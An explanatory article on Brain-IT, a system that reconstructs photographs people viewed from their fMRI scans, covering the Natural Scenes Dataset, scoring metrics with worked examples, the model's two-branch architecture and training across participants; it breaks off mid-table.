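# Brain-IT and the reconstruction of viewed images from fMRI brain scans

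## What is Brain-IT, and what does a brain scan record?

Brain-IT is an AI system that reconstructs the picture a person was looking at from a recording of their brain activity. Roman Beliy, Amit Zalcher, Jonathan Kogman, Navve Wasserman and Michal Irani built it at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, where Irani leads the group. They posted their paper to the preprint server arXiv on 29 October 2025. According to Live Science's *This AI finds patterns in visual brain activity and turns them into pictures*, they presented it at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in April 2026 and publicised it in September. Wide press coverage began then.

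The recordings come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. *Brain-IT* (Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard setup for this field. Volunteers lie in a scanner and look at photographs, and a model trains on the photographs paired with their scans. The model then receives only the scans for photographs that were not in its training data and has to produce a picture from each. Brain-IT's pictures often, but not always, come recognisably close to the originals. The paper includes failures in which the system got the content of a photograph more or less right and the layout wrong, and others where it was the other way round.

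### What fMRI measures

An MRI scanner detects the firing of nerve cells only indirectly, through changes in the blood around them. When the cells in a patch of brain become more active, nearby vessels widen and bring in more oxygen-rich blood than the cells use. Blood that has given up its oxygen is slightly magnetic and weakens the scanner's signal, so the fresh supply strengthens the signal slightly.

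The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and records one number for each voxel at each measurement. Brain-IT was trained on scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), a public collection that Allen, St-Yves and colleagues described in 2022 in *A massive 7T fMRI dataset to bridge cognitive neuroscience and artificial intelligence*. Its voxels are 1.8 millimetres on a side, or a little under six cubic millimetres. A cube of cortex that size holds something like a hundred thousand nerve cells or more, and fMRI records a single value for all of them.

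The blood response is also slow. It begins a second or two after a picture appears, peaks at around five seconds and takes perhaps ten more to fade. Each scan of the whole brain takes time too. In the NSD it took 1.6 seconds. The Gallant Lab used a weaker scanner to record people watching short film clips, and took one measurement every two seconds, which is a common rate.

In the NSD a new photograph came up every four seconds, so the response to one photograph was still building when the next appeared. Allen and colleagues had to pull the overlapping responses apart, and they did it with a general linear model. The model assumes that every photograph adds a curve of the same shape to a voxel's signal, and that only the height of the curve differs between photographs:

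signal(t) = β₁·h(t − t₁) + β₂·h(t − t₂) + … + noise

Here h is the shape of the blood response, t₁ and t₂ are the moments at which the photographs appeared, and each β is the height of the response to one photograph. The shape and the moments are known, so a computer can solve for the heights. Allen and colleagues improved on this basic method by choosing a shape for each voxel from a library of response curves, since the blood response varies across the brain. They also estimated noise from the data and removed it, and used ridge regression, which limits the extreme estimates that tend to arise when neighbouring responses overlap so much.

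For each photograph, a system like Brain-IT receives a list of β values, which are estimated response heights, one per voxel. It does not receive a recording of brain activity over time.

These estimates remain noisy. If a person sees the same photograph three times, a voxel's value differs each time. Allen and colleagues calculated that, after averaging over the three viewings, the photograph accounts for 36% of the variation in a typical visual voxel. The rest is measurement noise. Even a perfect prediction of such a voxel's response would correlate with the measured values at only √0.36, or 0.60. Reconstruction is still possible because it combines thousands of voxels.

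### How the visual cortex is laid out

In the visual cortex, nerve cells with similar functions tend to sit together. If they were mixed at random, averaging the activity of a hundred thousand of them would leave little to decode.

The areas that handle the first stages of vision, at the back of the head, contain a rough map of the visual field. Neighbouring points on the retina connect to neighbouring points in the cortex. The usual explanation is that this saves wiring, because a cell that detects edges has to compare adjacent points of the image, and the connections are shorter if the cells for those points are close together. The map is distorted, with far more cortex for the centre of gaze than for the margins, and each half of the visual field maps to the opposite side of the brain. Allen and colleagues recovered such maps from the NSD scans. They fitted a simple model that used only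 the local contrast in the photographs, and in all eight participants it produced good maps of the direction and distance from the centre of gaze to which each voxel responded. A scan therefore holds some information about where things were in a picture.

Areas further along combine the output of earlier ones over larger parts of the visual field. Their responses depend less precisely on where something appears and more on what kind of thing it is. Some respond most to faces, others to bodies or scenes, and some regions specialise in colour or shape. To illustrate this change, Allen and colleagues arranged photographs by the similarity of the activity patterns they evoked in one participant. In an area on the underside of the brain, the arrangement ran from people through animals to inanimate objects. The early areas showed no such order. Further forward, the researchers found tighter clusters,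 including one mostly of round foods and another mostly of people handling objects.

Allen and colleagues were careful not to conclude that these areas represent what things mean. Round foods also look alike, so a region that responds to certain shapes, whether or not they are food, could produce the same cluster. The distinction matters less for reconstruction than for neuroscience, because either kind of signal helps to narrow down what was in the photograph. Beliy and colleagues use both ends of the visual system. One part of Brain-IT predicts the content of a picture, and another predicts its edges, colours and layout.

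### The Natural Scenes Dataset

Irani's group used existing scans from the NSD, which is open to other researchers and listed in the Registry of Open Data on AWS, a catalogue of public datasets on Amazon's cloud service. The NSD is valuable because it holds so much data on each person. Most fMRI studies scan a few dozen people for about an hour, while Allen and colleagues scanned eight people for 30 to 40 sessions each over a year.

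Allen and colleagues used a 7-tesla scanner, more than twice as strong as the 3-tesla machines common in research, because a stronger magnetic field gives a clearer signal. Fourteen people came for a trial scan, and the researchers ranked them on the quality of their brain signals, their performance in the tasks and how still they kept their heads. The best eight went on to the full experiment. They were two men and six women aged 19 to 32, according to *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli*. Allen and colleagues estimated that the data would have been substantially worse without this selection. Every result on the NSD, including Brain-IT's, therefore comes from young, healthy people who did well in a trial scan.

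The photographs came from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes widely used in computer-vision research. Each appeared for three seconds, followed by a one-second gap. Participants kept their eyes on the centre of the screen and reported whether they had seen each photograph before at any point in the experiment. This memory task kept them attentive: each participant responded on more than 99% of trials on average. The fixed gaze also matters for decoding, because if the eyes move, the same object activates a different part of the cortical map.

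A session consisted of twelve five-minute runs and contained 750 photographs. In descriptions of Brain-IT, "one hour" means a single session and "40 hours" means the full set of 40 sessions for one person. The full set makes 30,000 viewings, enough to show 10,000 photographs three times each.

Each participant's 10,000 photographs were to include 9,000 that nobody else saw and 1,000 that all eight saw. The plan called for 8 × 9,000 + 1,000 = 73,000 different photographs, and Beliy and colleagues give about 73,000 as the number of image-scan pairs. But summer absences and the retirement of the scanner left four participants with only 30 to 32 sessions, so the participants saw 70,566 different photographs in total. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* identifies the four who finished as participants 1, 2, 5 and 7. Papers on reconstruction usually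 report scores averaged over these four, as do Beliy and colleagues.

The 1,000 shared photographs serve as the test set, so different people's scores are based on the same pictures. A system that trains on several people at once has to exclude these photographs from everyone's training data. Otherwise it could train on a test picture using one person's scans and then "reconstruct" it from another person's.

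Brain-IT uses data from only part of the brain, about 40,000 voxels per participant, mostly in areas related to vision. Beliy and colleagues used a version of the data that Alessandro Gifford and colleagues had prepared for a 2023 modelling contest.

### Decoders, encoders and image generators

A decoder is a model that turns brain activity into a picture, or into some description of a picture. An encoder predicts the brain activity that a picture would evoke. Brain-IT as a whole is a decoder, but an encoder from the same research group plays a large part in its training.

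Encoding is easier than decoding because a given photograph evokes a fairly definite response, apart from the noise. When Allen and colleagues trained encoders on the NSD for the earlier visual areas, the predictions came close to the limit set by noise. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels, the size at which Brain-IT's image generator was trained, consists of 196,608 numbers, while the scan supplies about 40,000, all of them noisy and many nearly redundant. A great many different pictures would fit the same scan, so a decoder needs another source of information about which of them are likely.

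Both kinds of model rely on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model learns as a description of something, so that similar things get similar lists. Two photographs of dogs would have similar embeddings, and a photograph of a bus would have a less similar one. Voxels can have embeddings too. Beliy told Live Science that in the group's encoder, every voxel has its own learned vector, which captures the image content the voxel responds to. Some voxels respond to edges, textures or a particular location, and others to faces or bodies. Two voxels with similar embeddings respond to similar content, even if they are in different places or in different people's brains.

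The extra information about likely pictures comes from a diffusion model, the type of image generator used in many programs that draw pictures from text. To train one, engineers add random noise to millions of images and have a neural network learn to remove it. The trained network can then produce a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time until a picture is left. *What the Brain Sees*, an explainer from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes how a text's embedding steers each step so that the noise turns into, for example, a dog on a beach. In brain decoding, an embedding predicted from the scan replaces the text's embedding.

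A diffusion model is trained on so many images that it can produce a convincing photograph even when the guidance is poor. Beliy and colleagues blame this for the main weakness of earlier systems, which produced attractive pictures that were often unfaithful to what the person had seen. So a sharp, realistic reconstruction is no evidence of good decoding, and someone has to compare it with the original image to judge its accuracy.

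### How researchers score a reconstruction

The most direct comparison is pixel by pixel. Pixel correlation takes the brightness values x of the original and y of the reconstruction and measures how closely they rise and fall together:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. A perfect copy scores 1 and an unrelated picture scores around 0. Suppose the original is a strip of four pixels that gets lighter from left to right, with values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the reconstruction has 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7. The sum in the numerator is 0.16, the two sums under the root are 0.20 and 0.16, and r comes to 0.89.

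Correlation ignores contrast. A washed-out reconstruction with values 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 would also score 0.89. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which Zhou Wang and colleagues introduced in 2004, does take contrast into account. Leaving out two small constants that prevent division by zero, it is

SSIM = [2x̄ȳ / (x̄² + ȳ²)] × [2·cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(y))]

The first factor compares average brightness. The second compares contrast and pattern together, using the variances of the two pictures and their covariance. Software computes SSIM in small windows across the picture and averages the results. On the four-pixel strip, the first reconstruction gets an SSIM of 0.89 and the washed-out one gets 0.67.

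Brain-IT, trained on the full data, scores 0.386 on pixel correlation and 0.486 on SSIM. These scores are somewhat low, but both measures heavily penalize small displacements. If a pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, it looks the same to a person, yet both scores are −1. Beliy and colleagues point out that researchers in this field usually compute SSIM on greyscale versions of the pictures, so reconstructing a red ball as green doesn't lower the score if the brightness is right. They therefore also report a colour version.

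Two-way identification asks for less than a match of pixels. A separate image-recognition network converts the reconstruction, the true photograph and some other photograph into embeddings. If the reconstruction's embedding correlates better with that of the true photograph than with the other's, the comparison counts as a win. The score is the share of wins, and guessing would give 50%. Here is an invented example with three photographs, in which each row gives the similarity of one reconstruction to the three originals:

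| Reconstruction of | Giraffe photo | Surfer photo | Clock tower photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giraffe | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Surfer | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Clock tower | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

The giraffe and surfer reconstructions each match their own original better than they match either of the other two photographs. The clock tower reconstruction scores 0.44 against its own original, 0.22 against the surfer photograph and 0.48 against the giraffe photograph, perhaps because the clock tower and giraffe originals both show something tall and thin against the sky. The correct original therefore scores higher in five of the six comparisons, or 83%.

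Brain-IT has to create the image itself, and the pool of photographs is used only for scoring. *MindEye2*, a paper by Scotti, Tripathy and colleagues on an earlier system of the same kind, calls this task reconstruction and distinguishes it from retrieval, in which a system picks the seen image from a set of candidates.

Beliy and colleagues compute two-way identification with four sets of features. Brain-IT scores 98.4% and 99.5% on features from an early and a later layer of AlexNet, an older recognition network, which reflect more of the visual detail. Features from the networks Inception and CLIP reflect more of the content, and Brain-IT scores 97.3% and 96.4% on these. Two other measures are distances between embeddings, for which lower is better.

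Beliy and colleagues warn against taking scores this close to 100% as a sign that the problem is almost solved. The test compares the true photograph with random ones, most of which are easy to beat. A reconstruction of a vague brown animal on grass will resemble a photograph of a giraffe more than one of a kitchen or a bus, even if the animal can't be identified. With 1,000 test photographs, a score of 96.4% means that the average reconstruction is closer to about 36 wrong photographs than to the right one. Beliy and colleagues added a stricter test, in which the reconstruction has to match the true photograph better than any of the 999 others. On the scans of participant 1, Brain-IT passed this test 39.3% of the time. That is a strong result, since guessing would succeed once in a thousand tries, but for about six photographs in ten, another picture was a better match.

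## How does Brain-IT turn a scan into a picture?

Brain-IT works in two stages. First, a neural network that Beliy and colleagues named the Brain Interaction Transformer (BIT) uses the scan to predict a detailed description of the photograph the person viewed. Image-generating networks then turn the description into a picture.

Separate branches of the system predict the two parts of the description. The semantic branch predicts the features that CLIP would produce for the photograph. CLIP is a model trained on images and their captions, so its features reflect what a picture contains. The low-level branch predicts the features of VGG, an older image-recognition network, which describe edges, colours, textures and layout. The researchers trained BIT separately for each branch, so Brain-IT contains two networks with the same design but different weights.

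These are the sizes at each step for a single photograph:

| Step | Form | Quantity of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | one response height per voxel | about 40,000 |
| Brain tokens | 128 lists of 512 | 65,536 |
| Semantic features | 256 lists of 1,664 | 425,984 |
| Low-level features | 7,190 lists of 512 | about 3.7 million |
| Coarse picture | 112 × 112 pixels in colour | 37,632 |
| Picture from the diffusion model | 256 × 256 pixels in colour | 196,608 |

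The description is far larger than the scan, but it can't contain more information about what this person saw than the scan does. The networks fill in the rest of the description using regularities they learned during training, such as which colours and shapes tend to occur together.

### From voxels to brain tokens

A fixed table assigns every voxel to one of 128 functional clusters, groups of voxels that respond similarly to images. The clusters are the same for all participants and are built from information provided by the group's encoder. Each cluster contains about 310 voxels per person on average.

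To reduce those 310 responses to one vector, the brain token, BIT multiplies each response xᵢ by the voxel's own embedding eᵢ, a list of 512 numbers. The direction of the resulting vector depends on what kind of voxel it is, and the length on how strongly it responded. Simply averaging the responses would lose the information about which voxels responded, and the voxels in a cluster are similar but not identical. Beliy and colleagues trained these embeddings for decoding, and report that they came out very different from the ones in the group's encoder.

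An attention layer then combines the vectors. Attention is a weighted average in which the network computes the weights afresh for each input. Each cluster has a learned list of 512 numbers, its query q, and a voxel's weight depends on how well its vector matches the query:

aᵢ = exp(q · xᵢeᵢ / √512) / Σⱼ exp(q · xⱼeⱼ / √512)

brain token = Σᵢ aᵢ xᵢeᵢ

The dot stands for multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results. The sums run over the voxels of one cluster, so the weights within a cluster add up to 1. Dividing by √512 keeps the exponentials from growing so large that a single voxel takes all the weight. The layer comes from *Masked Label Prediction* (2020), in which Yunsheng Shi and colleagues developed it for classifying items in a network of links. In Brain-IT, the links run from each voxel to its cluster. (Such layers also multiply the vectors by learned matrices,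 which the formula leaves out.)

This invented example uses three voxels, the query (1, 1), and embeddings of two numbers instead of 512, so the divisor is √2. A response of 0 means the voxel responded at its average level.

| Voxel | Embedding | Response to photo 1 | Weight | Response to photo 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.62 | 0.0 | 0.14 |
| B | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
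| C | (0, 1) | −1.0 | 0.07 | 2.0 | 0.58 |

For the first photograph, the three products are (2, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, −1). Their matches with the query, divided by √2, are 1.41, 0.71 and −0.71, and the exponentials of these are 4.11, 2.03 and 0.49. Dividing each exponential by their sum, 6.63, gives the weights in the table. The brain token is 0.62 × (2, 0) + 0.31 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.07 × (0, −1), or about (1.39, 0.08). For the second photograph it is (0.14, 1.29), which points in quite a different direction. Plain averages of the responses, 0.50 and 0.83, would not show that voxel A responded to one photograph and voxel C to the other.

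The formula works for any number of voxels, so Beliy and colleagues can train BIT on random subsets of them. For each training example, they draw 15,000 voxels at random from a participant's 40,000, with repeats allowed, which gives about 12,500 different voxels. This saves memory and keeps the network from relying too heavily on a few voxels, since any of them may be missing from the next example.

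Brain-IT's scores depend little on the choice of 128 clusters. Beliy and colleagues tried seven values from 8 to 512. With 128 clusters, pixel correlation was 0.386 and two-way identification with CLIP was 96.4%. With only 8 clusters, each containing about 5,000 of a person's voxels, the scores were 0.379 and 95.6%, and with 512 they were 0.392 and 96.1%. The voxel embeddings probably explain much of this stability, because they preserve some record of which voxels responded even when a cluster is very large.

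### From brain tokens to image features

The rest of BIT is a transformer, the type of network used in current language models. It uses attention to process the brain tokens in two ways.

Self-attention updates each brain token with a weighted mix of all 128, which lets the network combine information from different clusters. For example, activity in a cluster that responds to round shapes could indicate a plate, a clock or a wheel. Activity in clusters that respond to food or street scenes would help to tell which. Each layer runs self-attention eight times in parallel, with different learned weights, so that it can pick up several kinds of relation between tokens.

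BIT uses cross-attention to move information from the brain tokens to the image features. It has a second set of learned vectors, the query tokens, one for each feature it predicts. The semantic branch has 256 of them, each for one patch of the picture. A query token starts out the same for every scan, then collects a weighted mix of the brain tokens. The weights can differ from patch to patch, so the query token for the upper left corner can draw mostly on clusters that respond to that part of the visual field.

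BIT begins with one round of cross-attention, followed by five blocks that each have a self-attention layer for the brain tokens and a cross-attention layer for the query tokens. A final layer converts every query token to the length of the feature it represents. Beliy and colleagues adapted this design from a network that Letian Fu and colleagues built to fill in hidden parts of images.

The blocks contain no attention among the query tokens, so BIT predicts each patch separately from the same brain tokens. Training therefore takes less compute, because each step can cover only a sample of the features. For the low-level branch, Beliy and colleagues use a random 1,232 of the 7,190 features at each step. However, nothing in this part of the network directly makes neighbouring patches agree. If the prediction for one patch fits a horse and the prediction for the next fits a cow, the image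 generator has to reconcile them.

The attention weights can also show whether BIT uses the brain sensibly. According to an online summary of the ICLR version, Beliy and colleagues found that features on one side of the picture draw mainly on the opposite side of the brain, as expected from the anatomy of vision. Some brain tokens corresponded to particular places in the picture, and others to content such as faces, limbs or text.

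*Brain-IT-VQA* (Beliy, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2026) extends BIT beyond image features to predict language tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. A language model then uses these tokens to answer questions about the photograph.

### The semantic branch

The version of CLIP in Brain-IT, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14, divides a picture into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and represents each with a list of 1,664 numbers. These 256 lists preserve much more than the content CLIP is best known for capturing. Scotti and colleagues showed this when they built the image generator that Brain-IT uses. They retrained part of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a public diffusion model that draws pictures from text, to accept the 256 lists instead. When they gave it the true CLIP features of a photograph, it returned a nearly identical picture. Two-way identification with CLIP was 99.9% and pixel correlation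 was 0.676. If BIT could predict the CLIP features perfectly, Brain-IT's pictures would therefore be very close to the originals.

BIT's predictions are far from perfect, and the training has two steps to deal with that. In the first, Beliy and colleagues train BIT by itself to match CLIP. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the squared difference between the predicted and the true features:

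loss = Σ (predicted − true)²

When the evidence is weak, a squared loss favors predictions that average the possibilities. Suppose a scan is equally compatible with two photographs, and one of the 1,664 numbers would be 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The prediction with the smallest expected loss is 0.5, which fits neither. A full list of such averages may not correspond to any real picture. Scotti and colleagues saw a similar problem with MindEye2, whose generator often produced distorted pictures from features predicted from scans but rarely from the true features. They attributed this to the imperfect prediction of CLIP's features.

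In the second step, Beliy and colleagues connect BIT to the generator and train the two together. They no longer compare BIT's output with CLIP's. They use a diffusion model's usual training task, in which the generator estimates the noise ε in a noisy copy of the photograph, here with BIT's 256 lists c as guidance:

loss = ‖ε − ε̂(noisy picture, noise level, c)‖²

The hat marks the estimate. If c contains useful information about the photograph, the generator can separate noise from picture more accurately, and the loss falls. Training passes the error back through the generator to BIT. BIT can then depart from CLIP's features wherever others help the generator more, and the generator adjusts to the imperfect features that a scan yields. This second step runs for 10 passes through the training data, compared with 60 for the first, and its initial learning rate, which controls the size of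 each adjustment, is a fiftieth of the first step's. The smaller rate is sensible because the generator already produces good images, and large adjustments could make it worse.

### The low-level branch

VGG processes a picture in a series of layers. Early layers respond to small details such as an edge or a patch of colour, and later ones respond to larger patterns. Beliy and colleagues take features from five layers, computed on the photograph shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels. The first two layers yield 56 × 56 and 55 × 55 positions after some neighbours are merged, and the others yield 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7. Together they make up the 7,190 features that BIT predicts. More than six thousand of these come from the first two layers, so most of the description concerns fine local detail.

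Here the researchers use a contrastive loss called InfoNCE. It rewards a prediction p for being closer to the true feature v⁺ than to a set of wrong ones:

loss = −log [exp(p·v⁺/τ) / Σⱼ exp(p·vⱼ/τ)]

The sum includes the true feature and the wrong ones, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates them. If the scaled match p·v/τ is 3 for the true feature and 1 and 0 for two wrong ones, the fraction is e³ / (e³ + e¹ + e⁰) = 20.1 / 23.8 = 0.84, and the loss is 0.17. If all three matches were equal, the fraction would be a third and the loss 1.10. A prediction that fits every image about equally well therefore scores badly, although it might do well under a squared loss.

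The result is a set of predicted VGG features, which Brain-IT still has to turn into a picture. VGG can only convert pictures to features, so Brain-IT has to search for a picture whose features match the predicted ones. Adjusting the pixels directly could produce coloured speckle that matches the features but doesn't look like anything, so the search also has to favour natural-looking pictures.

Beliy and colleagues use a method from Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017). *Deep Image Prior* showed that an image-generating network is biased towards natural-looking pictures even before training. The network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, which makes it produce smooth areas and continuous edges much more readily than speckle. Ulyanov and colleagues used untrained networks to remove noise from photographs, sharpen them and fill in gaps. They also used the networks to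 turn a recognition network's features back into pictures, as Brain-IT does.

Brain-IT starts with a small network T whose weights Θ are random and feeds it a random input z. It passes the output through VGG, compares the features with BIT's predictions, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference:

find Θ that minimises Σ over the five layers of distance(VGG(T(z; Θ)), predicted features)

All five layers count equally. After 2,000 rounds of adjustment, the output of T is the coarse picture, which Brain-IT smooths by averaging over recent rounds. It then discards the network and trains a new one for the next scan. *DeepRED* (2019), a paper on restoring damaged images, explains that with a deep image prior, the training itself recovers the picture, so a program has to repeat the training for every image. Reconstructing a participant's 1,000 test photographs therefore takes two million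 rounds.

The untrained network has never processed an image of a giraffe, so it can't, as a diffusion model can, add one that the predicted features don't specify. This branch therefore lacks one large source of invented content. The coarse picture still reflects more than the brain's activity, because BIT has learned from thousands of photographs what VGG features usually look like.

Brain-IT's coarse pictures often contain shapes that a recognition network can use. MindEye2 also produces a blurry picture as an intermediate step, but it mainly shows roughly where the light and dark areas are. The two methods' pictures are similar by pixel correlation, at 0.438 for Brain-IT and 0.399 for MindEye2, but two-way identification with CLIP is 85.8% for Brain-IT's and only 57.2% for MindEye2's, which is not far above guessing.

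### How the two branches combine

A diffusion model settles the broad layout of a picture in its early steps and adds detail in the later ones. Brain-IT replaces the early steps with the coarse picture. It enlarges the picture to 256 by 256 pixels and converts it to the compressed form in which Stable Diffusion works. Then it mixes in some noise:

starting point = √α · coarse picture + √(1 − α) · noise

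The value α sets how much of the coarse picture remains when noise is added, from 0 (only noise) to 1 (the unchanged picture). Beliy and colleagues chose a level in between, matching step 14 of the 38-step schedule. Brain-IT starts there and runs the remaining steps, about 24, with the semantic features guiding the generator.

The noise lets the generator change the coarse picture by hiding its fine detail, including errors, while leaving large shapes and colours partly visible. The generator can turn a brown smear into an animal's back, but will tend to keep it brown and in the same place. Starting at an earlier step would add more noise and give the semantic branch more influence, while starting later would preserve more of the coarse picture, including its blur and mistakes.

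Finally, Brain-IT refines the picture by passing it through the ordinary version of SDXL, a step Beliy and colleagues adopted from MindEye2. This smooths textures and repairs details such as a cat's eyes. The researchers show pictures from before and after this step and describe the change as a slight improvement in perceptual quality.

Evidence from MindEye2 suggests that refinement does not make a picture more accurate. Scotti and colleagues asked people online which version looked more like the original photograph, and they chose the refined one 72% of the time. But two-way identification with CLIP fell from 94.5% to 93.0%, and an encoder's predictions from the refined pictures matched the participants' brain activity slightly less well. Pixel correlation rose from 0.278 to 0.322, but Scotti and colleagues had also blended their blurry picture into the refined one, making up a fifth of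 the result, and that alone could explain the rise. Details that refinement adds, such as sharper eyes on a cat, come from SDXL's training, not the scan. Anyone can make this comparison for Brain-IT by running the code that Beliy and colleagues published, which saves the coarse picture, the diffusion model's picture and the refined one separately.

### What each branch contributes

Beliy and colleagues measured what each branch contributes by scoring the pictures from each one alone and from the two together. For the low-level branch alone, they scored the coarse picture, made without a diffusion model.

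| Measure | Low-level alone | Semantic alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel correlation | 0.438 | 0.336 | 0.386 |
| SSIM | 0.505 | 0.431 | 0.486 |
| AlexNet, early layer | 97.4% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| AlexNet, later layer | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Inception | 95.9% | 96.1% | 97.3% |
| CLIP | 85.8% | 95.2% | 96.4% |

According to the online summary of the ICLR version, Beliy and colleagues left the SSIM and CLIP figures of this test unchanged.

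The coarse picture scores higher than the full system's output on the pixel measures. For pixel correlation, the combined score is almost exactly halfway between those of the two branches. Much of this drop occurs because pixel correlation penalises wrong detail more than missing detail. Suppose that 80% of the variation in a photograph's brightness comes from its broad layout and 20% from fine detail, such as blades of grass. A blurred copy with a perfect layout and no detail has a pixel correlation of √0.8, or 0.89. Adding realistic grass with all the blades in the wrong places lowers the correlation to 0.80, although most people would find the second picture more like the photograph.

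SSIM has a similar bias. When Scotti and colleagues fed their generator the true CLIP features, it produced pictures nearly identical to the originals, but their SSIM was only 0.232. That test used other photographs, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with those in the table. Still, Brain-IT's SSIM of 0.486 doesn't show that its pictures are closer to the originals than those were.

The diffusion model invents some of the detail, however, and the final picture's lower pixel scores reflect this. The coarse picture is more reliable for seeing where the photograph was light or dark, while the final picture is a better guide to what the photograph showed.

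The combined branches capture an image's content better than either branch alone. Two-way identification with CLIP rises from 95.2% for the semantic branch to 96.4% for the combination, which removes a quarter of the remaining errors, and with Inception it rises from 96.1% to 97.3%. The layout evidently helps the generator get the content right. In the examples that Beliy and colleagues show, the low-level branch supplies the colours of a computer screen and the desk under it, and in another picture the outlines of two giraffes, whose long necks considerably narrow down the possible animals.

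The low-level branch scores almost ten points below the semantic branch on CLIP but matches it on Inception, the other measure of content. This may be because Inception relies more on colour and texture, which the coarse picture has, while CLIP's training on captions makes it more sensitive to whether an object is recognisable. Whatever the reason, a high Inception score doesn't guarantee that a person could tell what is in the picture.

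Combining the branches improves reconstructions on average across many photographs, but when one branch is badly wrong about a particular scan, the other may not be able to correct it.

### Training time and computing cost

Beliy and colleagues trained the system on H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI data centres:

| Part | Chips | Hours | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level branch | 1 | 12 | 12 |
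| Semantic branch, matching CLIP | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Semantic branch, joint training with the generator | 4 | 10 | 40 |

Training takes 60 chip-hours in total. The branches can be trained independently, so with five chips the whole job would take 18 hours. Two-thirds of the computing goes into the joint training, which also needs the most memory because the large diffusion model is trained along with BIT. The instructions with the published code specify four H100s or two of the larger H200s for this step.

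These figures exclude some of the work. Before training BIT, the researchers have to train their encoder, sort the voxels into clusters and generate artificial scans for extra photographs. They also start from CLIP, VGG and SDXL, which other organisations trained at much greater expense. Converting SDXL alone took Scotti and colleagues 110,000 training steps on eight A100 chips.

Retraining Brain-IT would be much easier than collecting another dataset like the Natural Scenes Dataset, which it was trained on. A research group could retrain the model in a day or two with a handful of rented chips, whereas the dataset took at least 280 hours of scanning on a type of machine that few institutions own.

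## How does it learn from several brains, and why is one hour enough for a new person?

Brain-IT trains on all eight NSD participants together. Beliy and colleagues report that it can then adapt to another person with one hour of scans. Combining data from several people is difficult because the same photograph produces a different scan in every brain.

### Why scans differ from person to person

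Brains differ in how they fold and in the size and exact position of their visual areas. The 5,000th voxel on one participant's list may respond to edges in the upper left of a picture, while the 5,000th on another's may respond to faces. The lists also differ in length, from 39,198 to 39,548 voxels in the version of the NSD that the Weizmann group uses. A network that relies on a certain kind of voxel being at each position in its input would therefore fail on a second person.

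Anatomical alignment solves part of the problem. Software warps each brain until its folds match those of a standard template, which brings corresponding areas to roughly the same place. The match is too coarse for single voxels. *The Wisdom of a Crowd of Brains* (Beliy, Wasserman and colleagues, 2024) grouped the voxels of participants 1 and 2 by what the voxels respond to. Both people had groups for food, faces, written text and outdoor scenes in nearby parts of the brain, but even after anatomical alignment, more than half of the voxel positions in each group differed between the two people.

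Other researchers align whole scans by function. For each person, they train a separate conversion that turns the complete scan into a list of numbers with the same meaning for everybody. *The Pictorial Cortex* (2026) notes that several recent decoders for multiple people depend on such conversions. MindEye2, for example, uses a linear layer to reduce a participant's 13,000 to 18,000 voxels to 4,096 numbers. With 15,000 voxels, that layer has about 61 million weights, and a new person's layer has to be estimated from that person's scans alone. What the network has learned about one face-responsive voxel doesn't help it interpret a similar voxel in another brain, or even in the same brain.

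Whole-scan alignment also loses some information. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) converted each NSD participant's scans to embeddings, rotated these into a common space, and predicted one participant's voxel responses from another's embeddings. The predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.350 on average, about 81% of the 0.431 achieved with embeddings from the same person. Some of the loss may reflect real differences in how two people respond to a picture, which no alignment could remove.

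The Weizmann group had also worked on mappings between whole brains. In *Functional Brain-to-Brain Transformation with No Shared Data* (2024), Navve Wasserman and colleagues learned to convert one person's scans into another's when the two had seen different pictures in different scanners. To get matching pairs, they used encoders to predict how each person would have responded to pictures that neither had seen.

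The researchers stopped treating a scan as a single unit in their next encoder. They reasoned that two people's complete scans rarely match, but individual voxels often do, both between brains and within one brain.

### The Universal Brain Encoder

The result was the Universal Brain Encoder, which takes a picture and the embedding of one voxel and predicts that voxel's response. Each voxel of each participant has its own embedding, a list of 256 numbers, and the rest of the network is shared across all voxels and participants. The encoder can handle scans with any number of voxels because it predicts them one at a time.

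The encoder starts with features from DINOv2, an image network that Meta trained on a very large collection of unlabeled photographs. DINOv2 divides the picture into patches and processes them through 24 layers. The encoder uses features from five of these layers because some voxels respond to simple detail and others to content. Two attention steps then select the features relevant to each voxel.

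Spatial attention determines which parts of the picture count. A linear layer turns the voxel's embedding e into a query, and each patch gets a weight from the same kind of exponential formula that BIT uses to weight voxels. Here the weight depends on how well the query matches a list that describes the patch's content and position. The encoder averages the features over the patches with these weights and passes the result through a small network. Functional attention then determines which features count. Each feature f has a learned list g_f, and its match with the voxel's embedding sets the feature's weight:

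predicted response = Σ_f (e · g_f) m_f

Here m_f is the amount of feature f that remains after the spatial step.

In a much simplified, invented example, a picture has two patches and two features. The left patch has a value of 0.9 for "edges" and 0.1 for "face", and the right patch has 0.3 for "edges" and 0.8 for "face".

| Voxel | Weight, left patch | Weight, right patch | Weight, edges | Weight, face | Predicted response |
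|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.84 |
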